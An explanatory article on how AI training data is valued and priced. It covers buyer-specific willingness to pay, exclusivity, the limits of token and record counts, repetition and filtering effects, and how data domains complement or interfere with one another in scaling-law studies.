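# Valuing and pricing AI training data: why its worth depends on the buyer, on other data and on who else has it

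## What does it mean for a dataset to be worth something to a buyer?

Training data is the text, images, recordings and other examples that developers use to build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers take much of it free from the public internet, but they also license it from publishers and other owners or pay people to produce it. Training data has no standard price, and a dataset that one company would pay millions for can be nearly useless to another.

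A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. Developers run examples through the function, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number, and the right answer is the next token. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a line of Jane Austen that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make "people" more likely. This repeats for each later token, across millions or billions of documents.

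Pretraining uses most of the data and computing power and gives a model its general command of language. Fine-tuning, or post-training, then uses fewer, more carefully chosen examples to teach the model a particular task or manner of responding. The two stages are not sharply separated. Apple, for instance, began with bulk web text and moved over several stages to a mixture with longer, better and licensed material. The stage still matters to a seller because, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), the value of pretraining data depends on volume, while curated post-training data sells at premium prices.

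Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also propose a hierarchy of units in which data changes hands, since researchers, economists and regulators each count something different.

| Unit | What it is | Typical form of exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | The smallest piece a model processes | Metered use of a model |
| Record | One observation or labelled example | Labelling platforms |
| Dataset | A curated collection of records | Licences |
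| Corpus | A collection of datasets | Pretraining collections |
| Stream | A continuous, time-ordered feed | Paid access to the feed |

The Pile, a corpus for language models, combines 22 subsets, including an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles. Training data is traded mainly in datasets, and most questions about its value concern whether a buyer should add one dataset to what it already has.

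### Nonrival, but only partly excludable

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the observation that data is nonrival, meaning that many parties can use it at once without using it up. A kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time can be used only once, whereas a million labelled images can train any number of models simultaneously. To show how unusual this is for an input to production, Jones and Tonetti imagine every car worker using the industry's entire stock of machinery at the same moment.

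Nothing physical stops the owner of a dataset from supplying it to several buyers. Comparisons with oil are therefore misleading, because a barrel can go to only one refinery, and the price determines which one. Labour is like oil in this respect, even when it produces data. A mathematician who spends an afternoon writing problems for one AI company cannot spend it writing for another, but both companies can train on the finished problems.

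A seller can charge for a nonrival good only if it is excludable, meaning that the seller can withhold it from people who do not pay. Jones and Tonetti think data is easier to withhold than ideas, because owners can encrypt it and monitor its use. For example, carmakers keep their driving data private, although the idea of machine learning is public. But encryption protects a dataset only until somebody has a readable copy, and copies cost almost nothing to make, so Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data only partially excludable.

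After that point the owner depends on contracts and copyright, and the reach of copyright in the United States is uncertain. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law. The court rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This was the first such decision by a US appeals court, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026). However, the case did not involve generative AI, and the court's reasoning was under seal. In early November it was still unsettled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work in general, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

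Because data is nonrival, many firms can use the same dataset, but that doesn't mean many would profit from it. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research organisation, makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti, citing the bankruptcy of the casino company Caesars Entertainment. Assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, the largest asset in the dispute, yet an official report expected it to be hard to sell because another company would struggle to fit it into its own programme. The objection doesn't refute nonrivalry, but it is a reason not to assume that broad use always brings large gains, and it suggests asking what a dataset is worth to a particular buyer.

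### The most a buyer would pay

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give rather than go without the dataset. Write *D* for the dataset and *w* for willingness to pay:

*w* = profit(holdings + *D*; *R*) − profit(holdings; *R′*)

The first term is the profit the buyer expects if it obtains *D*, before subtracting the price. The second is the profit it expects if it refuses. *R* is the set of rivals that have *D* if this buyer buys it, and *R′* is the set that have it if this buyer does not. Profit here is what remains after the cost of cleaning the data and training on it.

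**Holdings** are the data the buyer already has or can get free. They appear in both terms, so a dataset adds no value by letting the buyer do what it could already do. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gives an example of two companies that each run a classifier to catch harmful chatbot responses. Company A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Company B's wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. With equal numbers of safe and harmful responses, both are right 70% of the time. A dataset that removes 20% of the false alarms and 40% of the misses would raise A's accuracy by 10 percentage points and B's by 10.4, because B has more misses. The difference is small because the companies' error rates are similar. A company with hardly any misses would gain less. A seller who knew only each company's accuracy could not tell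 that B would gain more than A.

Individual works are also cheap because buyers already hold large corpora. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a market in which the marginal value of one more item falls toward zero as the stock of similar data grows, and that value is a ceiling on the item's price. The marginal value of a single work within a massive training corpus is often already close to zero, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Free public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, also lower the value of anything that resembles them.

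The plus sign means "trained together with", and the datasets' values don't necessarily add up. Suppose a company will deploy a classifier only if it is at least 80% accurate, a condition used in an example in *Data Market Platforms* (Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam and Franklin, 2020). A dataset that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% is worth nothing by itself. If the company already has a second dataset that adds the remaining four points, the first is worth the entire profit from deployment. Datasets can also overlap, so that owning one makes the other nearly redundant.

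**Use** enters through the profit function. Legal documents help a model meant for legal work, and an image model trained mainly on landscapes is unlikely to do well on quilt designs or cartoons. Castro Fernandez and colleagues argue from such cases that the value of data is primarily extrinsic, meaning it comes more from the buyer's task than from features of the data such as completeness or freshness. Fresh records are usually preferable, but an analyst studying a past year needs that year's records. Two buyers might get the same improvement in accuracy and still differ in *w* because one sells to hospitals and the other runs a free app.

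**Exclusivity** affects a dataset's value through *R* and *R′*. A company competing on the quality of its model cares how that model compares with its rivals'. In the setting of *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023), two firms that buy the same consumer data pursue the same customers and reduce each other's profit, whereas firms that buy different data can avoid this competition. A buyer may also gain when a collaborator obtains the same data, as *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes.

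Some invented figures show how much the two sets matter. A buyer with one rival expects a profit of $100 million if neither firm has *D*, $110 million if it alone has *D*, $104 million if both do, and $92 million if only the rival does.

| Situation | Calculation | *w* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival never gets *D* | 110 − 100 | $10 million |
| The rival gets *D* either way | 104 − 92 | $12 million |
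| The sale is exclusive, and the rival gets *D* if the buyer refuses | 110 − 92 | $18 million |

The dataset and the buyer's holdings are the same in every row. In the second row, the buyer is only $4 million better off than it would be if *D* did not exist, but it would still pay $12 million because refusing would leave it behind. Different figures could reverse the order of the first two rows.

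A budget can keep a buyer from paying what a dataset is worth to it. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a buyer's maximum willingness to pay as the smaller of the money it has left and the extra benefit over the best set of datasets it would otherwise have chosen. The formula for *w* leaves out the budget limit, which is reasonable for a large AI company but less so for a start-up.

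### Cost, value and price

People who say what a dataset is "worth" may have any of four amounts in mind.

The *cost of production* is what the owner spent on collecting, writing, labelling or cleaning the data. Sellers often start from this cost when they set a price, as Castro Fernandez and colleagues observe, while buyers start from the profit they expect from the data. The cost and the expected profit need not match. An owner can spend $5 million assembling records that every likely buyer already has, and a company can accumulate valuable data as a by-product of another business at almost no extra cost.

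The *value to one buyer* is *w*, which differs from company to company and changes as each company's holdings grow.

The *value to society* counts the benefits to everyone who uses the data and to their customers, less harms such as loss of privacy. It can be far above any single buyer's *w*. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer from images. Doctors everywhere would benefit if competing programs could all learn from every hospital's patients, but each hospital may gain too little from selling its images to make that happen. Jones and Tonetti explain in *Consumers should own their data* that firms are also reluctant to sell data because a rival might use it to replace them, although society loses much less than the firm does when that happens. In their model, firms that own data sell competitors 25% of what consumers would choose to sell if consumers owned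 it, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2020). That percentage depends on the model's assumptions and was not measured in an actual market.

Value to society can also be less than *w*. In the exclusive sale above, $8 million of the buyer's $18 million comes from not being the firm left without the data. Some of that may be profit that would otherwise have gone to the rival.

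The *price* is what the buyer pays. It cannot exceed *w*, because the buyer would then do better to refuse, and it cannot fall below the seller's reservation price, the least the seller would accept. If the data already exists, the money spent producing it is gone whether or not the sale goes ahead, so the reservation price is the cost of supplying a copy plus whatever the seller loses by selling. For a non-exclusive licence to a company in an unrelated business, the reservation price may be very low. In an exclusive sale, the seller gives up every other sale it could have made. If it sells to a competitor, it may lose customers; Ross, for example, was building a rival to Thomson Reuters' own research service. If the reservation price exceeds *w*, no price suits both sides.

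Production cost matters earlier, when someone is deciding whether to create the data. Zhang and colleagues require that a seller's total revenue cover this fixed cost. Because data is nonrival, the seller can sell the same data to several buyers, so no single price needs to cover the whole cost.

Where the price falls between the limits depends on bargaining power and on what each side knows. Zhang and colleagues study a seller who can estimate every buyer's maximum and posts one price for all. In that case, the price that brings in the most money always equals some buyer's maximum. Suppose two buyers would pay at most $12 million and $7 million, and neither cares whether the other has the data. The seller makes $12 million by charging $12 million, and $14 million by charging $7 million, because both buy. Charging $9 million brings in only $9 million, because the second buyer won't buy and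 the first would have paid more. Actual sellers seldom know these maximums. On the data marketplaces that Castro Fernandez and colleagues describe, sellers post prices without knowing what buyers would pay, and buyers don't know how useful the data will be when they pay for it.

### The problem as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas pose it

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas first posted their research agenda in 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It records past deals and lists four open problems in the economics of data. The first is how to value a dataset whose worth "depends on context, composition, and who has access". In the formula, context and composition are the buyer's use and holdings, and access is *R* and *R′*. They call for ways to measure context and composition, models in which one buyer's valuation depends on what other buyers obtain, and a way to discover prices "when inspection enables copying".

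That last condition makes data harder to price than other unusual goods. To estimate profit(holdings + *D*; *R*), a buyer has to know what *D* contains and how it interacts with the buyer's own data, which the seller has never seen. The most reliable way to find out is to examine *D* or, better, to train on it. But unlike someone who inspects a building, a company that inspects a dataset may leave with a perfect copy, and it would then pay only for a clean legal title. Inspection also does not establish who holds the copyright or whether the people in the records consented.

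## Why do token and record counts fail to measure value?

A seller can easily count the tokens or records in a dataset and state the total without showing the buyer any of them. The buyer can then check the total on delivery. Regulators also use counts. The European Union requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that lists size in wide bands (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion), according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template's level of detail as a compromise between disclosure and protecting trade secrets.

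Counts also have some scientific support. Developers judge a language model partly by its loss, a measure of its prediction error, and lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss. A common form is:

loss = *E* + *A* / (parameters)^α + *B* / (tokens)^β

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and the letters are constants estimated from the runs. More tokens always lower the predicted loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a similar amount of computing because its developers trained it on four times as much data.

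However, the formula treats every token as new and equally useful. Buyers and sellers make a similar assumption when they price data by the unit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that data is usually priced this way when the units are clearly defined and worth about the same, as with books or minutes of video. Tokens and web pages often meet neither condition.

### Tokenizers

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each family of models tends to have its own. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran about 2,000 English news sentences through seven tokenizers. The one for Anthropic's recent Claude models produced 84,000 tokens, and the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. A seller charging by the token could raise the bill by more than half by choosing the Claude tokenizer. Counts can also change between versions of one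 company's models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input.

The differences are larger in languages a tokenizer wasn't designed for. In Serval's test, the Khmer translation took 2.4 times as many tokens as the English original with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's. For Marathi, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a ratio of 5.04 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.39 with one from the Indian company Sarvam. A count can also be misleadingly low. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found that a tokenizer built for Portuguese replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a single "unknown" token.

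This is the easiest problem to fix, since a contract can specify a tokenizer or use character counts instead. But character counts for the same text also differ between languages. The French translation in Serval's test was 18% longer than the English.

### Copies

A record count can include many copies of the same record. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus built from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl and some curated collections. Removing exact copies reduced the number of documents by about 17%, to 40.21 billion, before the developers looked for near-copies.

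Near-copies are harder to find. Crawlers revisit the same page, and software that looks for matching text can miss the new version after a small edit or formatting change. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports clusters of hundreds of thousands of redundant documents, with up to 99.96% duplication inside a cluster.

Whether two texts are effectively duplicates depends partly on the model, so even thorough cleaning does not produce one correct count. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, made altered copies of 1,000 documents, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text would shift the model's weights. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models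 they were much more alike, so the translation would have taught the model less that was new. A dataset with the same manuals in four languages may therefore contain fewer useful documents for a buyer with a stronger model.

How much this harms a finished model is less certain. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they trained on exact copies instead, which they regard as a worst case.

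### What a repeated token is worth

Developers also repeat data on purpose. A company with 100 million tokens of German can do a billion tokens' worth of German training by going through them ten times. The question is how many fresh tokens would have done the same good, a quantity known as effective data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a study from Apple, calculate it as:

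*D*_T = *D*_target (1 + ρ(*r*)), with ρ(*r*) = *r*₁ (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))

*D*_target is the number of unique tokens in the scarce dataset, and *r* is the number of passes through it. ρ(*r*) is the total value of the repeats as a multiple of the first pass's value. The constant *r*₁ sets how fast repeats lose their value. On the first pass, *r* is 1, ρ is 0, and every token counts in full. The next few passes count almost in full because ρ is close to *r* − 1 while *r* is small. After many passes, the exponential term approaches zero and ρ approaches *r*₁, so effective data can never exceed (1 + *r*₁) times the number of unique tokens.

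The formula comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who estimated the constant at about 15 for a corpus repeated in full. Sedova and colleagues estimate it separately for each setting they study. The table shows the results for 100 million unique tokens with constants of 10 and 15.

| Passes | Tokens processed (millions) | Effective tokens if *r*₁ = 10 (millions) | Effective tokens if *r*₁ = 15 (millions) |
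| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 195 | 197 |
| 4 | 400 | 359 | 372 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 693 | 777 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 950 | 1,177 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,489 |
| Upper limit | – | 1,100 | 1,600 |

This matters to a buyer because repeating old data is an alternative to buying new data. Suppose two companies each have 100 million tokens of German, and a seller offers both of them the same 300 million more, of equal quality and with no overlap. The first company plans to train on 400 million tokens of German, counting repeats. If *r*₁ is 15, it gets 372 million effective tokens from four passes through its own data, or 400 million if it buys the new data. The second company plans to train on 4 billion. It gets 1,489 million effective tokens from 40 passes through its own data, or 3,107 million from ten passes through the combined 400 million. The purchase adds 28 million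 effective tokens for the first company and about 1.6 billion for the second.

For some years the usual advice was to stop after about four passes through the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues had trained more than 400 models and found that up to four passes made little difference compared with fresh data. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion. But those experiments repeated the entire corpus rather than part of it.

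Sedova and colleagues studied the more common case in which a developer mixes scarce data with abundant data that never repeats. They did over 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce data was German, French or Swahili text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers or highly rated web pages, and they measured loss on held-out text of the same kind. The best number of passes over the scarce data rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. They attribute this to the abundant data, which keeps giving the model something new and so delays when it starts to memorise the scarce data.

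In one test, a formula that ignored the declining value of repeated data and counted every repeat as a fresh token led to poor mixtures. The best mixture would have reached the same loss with a median of 88% fewer training tokens, compared with 26% fewer for mixtures chosen with the effective-data formula.

However, ρ never falls, so the formula's predicted loss for a fixed mixture can only improve as training continues. In the actual runs, loss eventually rose when the model had seen the scarce data too often. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass through the same data finished worse than that single pass. No value of *r*₁ can produce that result. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore keeps the full token count and adds a separate penalty for repetition,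 which is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets.

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens without the formula, by also training models on fresh data and finding how many fresh tokens gave the same loss. In a second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 per parameter. With unique data fixed at a billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best with about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion did best with fewer than four. A buyer with a large model therefore exhausts the same dataset in fewer passes.

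The counts alone did not determine the outcome. When Chai and Xiong showed the model each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of returning to it on later passes, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the order within each pass changed loss by less than 0.01. The kind of text also mattered. By the sixteenth pass, results on computer code were well past their best, while results on books had not begun to get worse. The models were small by current standards and trained without some common safeguards against memorisation, so the exact thresholds may not apply to commercial models.

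### Quality depends on the training budget

Datasets with similar token counts can also differ in quality. Sedova and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score web documents, made four datasets from the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and cut each to between 132 and 139 million tokens. The model trained on the top 1% had the lowest loss throughout training, followed by those trained on the top 5%, 10% and 20%, in that order.

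In practice, a stricter cut-off leaves a smaller dataset, which has to be repeated more during training. When Sedova and colleagues allowed the dataset sizes to differ, the best cut-off changed as training went on. Documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the best results until the model had processed about 5 billion tokens in total. After that, the wider band from the 90th to the 99th percentile was better. By 30 billion tokens, the wider band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens.

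With more data to choose from, the wider band took longer to overtake the narrower one. With five times as much data in each band, it took the lead at about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, the narrower band was still ahead when the experiment ended at 30 billion tokens.

A buyer planning a run of 3 billion tokens should therefore prefer the narrower selection, and one planning 30 billion should prefer the wider one, even if both have the same holdings, customers and rivals. The computing budget affects both profit terms in the formula for willingness to pay. Only some buyers should pay extra for data advertised as "the top 5%".

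These experiments used models of about 100 million parameters and measured loss on the same examples of good text that were used to train the classifier. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, used larger models and tested them on other kinds of text. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of it. Training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six when computing power was low, but the best at the highest level tested. They project that unfiltered data would also become the best choice for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They therefore still expect filtering to help developers with limited computing power.

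Researchers disagree about how fast the best cut-off moves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that a developer with ten times the computing power should keep about 1.8 times as much of one web corpus but only 1.4 times as much of another. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs, and suggests that the other result depends on extrapolation. The case for moving the cut-off is strongest when good data is so scarce that the larger buyer would have to repeat it many times.

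### Valuing data by the labour behind it

Another approach is to price the labor needed to produce the data. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of large language models (LLMs) from scratch. They assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

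Both assumptions are deliberately low. At 30 words a minute, a writer has almost no time to think, let alone do research or revise. The method puts the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

Even so, the totals are very large. Kandpal and Raffel examined 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and found that the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap. Of ten organisations that train such models, the cost of the text exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight and 100% for three.

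Kandpal and Raffel ask what the people who wrote the text are owed. They note that data could also be valued by its market price or its likely benefits, but they use labour cost because their subject is compensation. They assume low wages and fast writing, which strengthens their argument because more realistic figures would make the unpaid bill larger. Their estimate still only partly answers what fair pay would be, because people wrote most of this text for reasons other than training AI, and some were paid at the time.

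Pricing data by word count is a poor measure of what a buyer gains. It multiplies the number of words by a constant and ignores their quality, so a page of spam costs as much as a page of a textbook. It also gives every buyer the same figure, whatever data that buyer already holds.

Labour cost limits the price only when a buyer could commission equally useful text, because the buyer would not then pay an owner more than the commission would cost. To use that limit, the buyer would need a realistic estimate for the particular text it wants. Judging by the *Britannica* figures, that estimate could be hundreds of times the cost of typing the text at the minimum wage.

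## How does a dataset's worth change with the other data it is trained with?

The data a buyer already holds can make a new dataset nearly worthless or much more useful. Two datasets are substitutes if having one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. To tell which they are, compare the gain from adding both with the sum of the gains from adding each alone. For datasets *X* and *Y*:

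interaction = gain(*X* + *Y*) − gain(*X*) − gain(*Y*)

The interaction is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. If it is zero, each dataset is worth the same with or without the other.

The table applies two extreme cases from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) to a company that wants to predict a yes-or-no fact about its customers. The answer is "yes" for half of them, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Each dataset adds one yes-or-no field per customer. Gains in accuracy are in percentage points.

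| Case | Gain from *X* | Gain from *Y* | Gain from both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes: both datasets contain the same field, which gives the answer | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Complements: the answer is "yes" only when the two fields differ | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |

Most pairs are less extreme. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading is worth less to someone who has already seen the clouds. Temperature and dew point are each only loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together, so each makes the other more useful. Whether two pieces of information are substitutes also depends on the decision. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any non-trivial pieces of information are substitutes for every decision, and their answer was largely no.

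### Giving each kind of data its own effect

Measuring an interaction directly takes four training runs: one on the buyer's holdings alone, one with each dataset added, and one with both. This is expensive for large models, so researchers try to estimate interactions from scaling laws. They start from the ordinary law in the previous section, which treats all tokens alike. With *N* for the number of parameters and *D* now standing for the number of training tokens, it predicts the loss *L* as:

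*L* = *L*∞ + *A*·*N*^(−α) + *B*·*D*^(−β)

*L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The exponent β sets how fast more data reduces the last term. At a typical β of 0.2, doubling the tokens cuts that term by 13%.

In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) made the data term depend on the kind of text. They collected 52 open models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had documented the training data. They sorted that data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and general web text) and tested the models on 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or texts). Thirty of the models came from a project that had trained similar models on deliberately different datasets, some of them without code.

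In their law, each benchmark has its own constants, and the data term becomes:

*B*·*D*^(−β) × the product, over all domains *k*, of (*u*_k·*D*)^(−γ_k·*u*_k)

Here *u*_k is domain *k*'s share of the corpus, so *u*_k·*D* is the number of tokens from that domain. If every γ is zero, the product is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary law. If the whole corpus comes from one domain, the term becomes *B*·*D*^(−(β + γ_k)), so γ_k is how much that domain changes the exponent. For a mixture, the exponent on *D* is β plus the average of the γs, weighted by each domain's share.

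The table shows the fitted values of γ for HumanEval (programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.005 | −0.22 |
| Web | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
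| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Moving 1% of a corpus from web text to mathematics would therefore raise the HumanEval exponent by about 0.018. Encyclopedias have a positive γ for school mathematics and a negative γ for programming, so the sign can depend on the buyer's use. A negative γ, which Hamidieh and colleagues call interference, means that a domain's tokens reduce loss more slowly than the benchmark's baseline rate. Even with a negative γ, adding books to an otherwise unchanged corpus might not make the model worse.

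These values greatly improved predictions of how well a model would do at programming, about which the number of tokens alone had explained little. Hamidieh and colleagues tested the predictions on models they had left out of the fit. R², the share of the variation between models that a formula accounts for, rose from 0.41 to 0.92 on HumanEval and from 0.20 to 0.88 on MBPP, both sets of programming problems.

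They also fitted separate curves to models trained on different versions of one corpus. The data exponent for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 with code removed. Halving the data term would take about 4.7 times as many tokens at the higher exponent and about 47 times as many at the lower one. A developer with no code in its training data would therefore get much less from each later purchase of general text, at least for coding.

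The HumanEval results measure how well a model predicts a correct program, not whether it can write one. More than half of the models solved no HumanEval problems, which left too little variation to fit a curve. Models with lower prediction error tended to solve more problems, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54 on HumanEval and −0.39 on MBPP). A buyer that earns money only from working programs can't assume its profit will follow these curves.

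### A term for pairs of domains

The values of γ describe how well each domain suits a benchmark. To allow for complements, Hamidieh and colleagues added a term that applies only when two domains are both present. It replaces *D* in the *D*^(−β) factor with a number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = *D* × exp(sum over pairs of (γ_k + γ_k′)·σ_kk′·*s*_kk′)

The quantity *s* is close to the logarithm of the number of tokens in the smaller of the two domains, and it is zero if either is absent. The coefficient σ measures how strongly the pair interacts and is the same for every benchmark. Suppose the sum is 0.2. A corpus of 100 billion tokens then acts like one of 122 billion, because exp(0.2) is about 1.22. If the sum comes from a single pair, removing either domain also removes the gain of 22 billion tokens.

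The largest estimates of σ were 2.55 for code with science, 2.40 for code with mathematics, and 2.39 for questions and answers with web text. The clearest negative estimate was for mathematics with books. A positive σ does not help on every benchmark, because the formula multiplies it by the sum of the two domains' γs. When that sum is negative, a positive σ reduces the effective tokens.

Similarity in topic does not explain which pairs of datasets had high values. Hamidieh and colleagues compared sample documents using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Code scored 0.31 with both science and mathematics, while web text scored 0.50 with books but the two showed no interaction. A seller therefore cannot find buyers whose data complements its own just by looking for similar text.

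The evidence for the pair term is much weaker than the evidence for the domain effects. Adding the pair term raised the median R² across benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912, and it lowered the mean from 0.906 to 0.903. An older law with no pair term reached a median of 0.910 after Hamidieh and colleagues added model size and token count, although its worst R² on any benchmark was much lower. The pair estimates may be right, but most of the improvement in prediction comes from knowing how much each domain helps on each benchmark.

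### What the validation runs add

Hamidieh and colleagues caution that their estimates are associations. The developers of the 52 models chose the mixtures for their own reasons, and other differences between the models may have affected the results. Although the mixtures covered eight domains, two patterns accounted for 95% of the variation: the share of code, and the combined share of books, science and law, which tended to rise and fall together. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of books from that of science.

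They therefore trained new models on mixtures that the law predicted would be best or worst for three benchmarks. For HumanEval, the predicted best was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. The five other domains in each mixture made up 2% each. A balanced mixture gave equal weight to all seven domains. The table shows the error in predicting correct answers, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

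| Benchmark and model size | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, 30 million parameters | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K, 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| IFEval, 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| HumanEval, 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K, 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval, 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

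The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. This is good evidence that the domain effects are more than accidents of which models were available, especially since mathematics had never made up more than a few per cent of the original corpora. The predictions were less reliable for the balanced mixture, which did not come second in three of the six comparisons, including one, the smaller model on IFEval, where it came first.

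However, these runs tested only the domain effects. The HumanEval mixture contained both mathematics and code, so its success could come from their separate contributions. To show that the two are complements, Hamidieh and colleagues would also have needed to train models on mixtures with mathematics but no code, with code but no mathematics, and with neither. The new models were also very small, and the researchers say that larger ones still need testing.

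### When does code help mathematics?

A larger controlled experiment makes the link between code and mathematics less certain. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a 10-trillion-token corpus and ran ablations, experiments that train a model with and without one type of data. They separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanations, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then replaced only the programs with more of all the other data.

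Models trained with the programs scored 14.38% lower on average across mathematics benchmarks than models trained without them. Their scores were 0.4% higher on GSM8K but 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Mathematics data raised scores by 37% on Codeforces, a competitive programming test, but lowered them by 17% on CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code.

This doesn't flatly contradict Hamidieh and colleagues, whose coefficient for code on GSM8K was also small and who did not test the harder mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger benefits partly because they counted mixed text and markup languages as code. If so, annotated notebooks and bare programs could have opposite effects on the same buyer's mathematics scores, even though a seller might call both "code".

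The label "mathematics" is also too broad. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of their mathematics data with more structured examples that set out intermediate steps, without changing the total amount of mathematics data. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%.

The experiment held the total number of training tokens fixed, so adding programs meant using less of the other data. A developer with the budget for a longer run might add them without cutting anything. A developer can also leave an unhelpful dataset out of training after acquiring it, so interference alone can lower what it would pay towards zero but not below.

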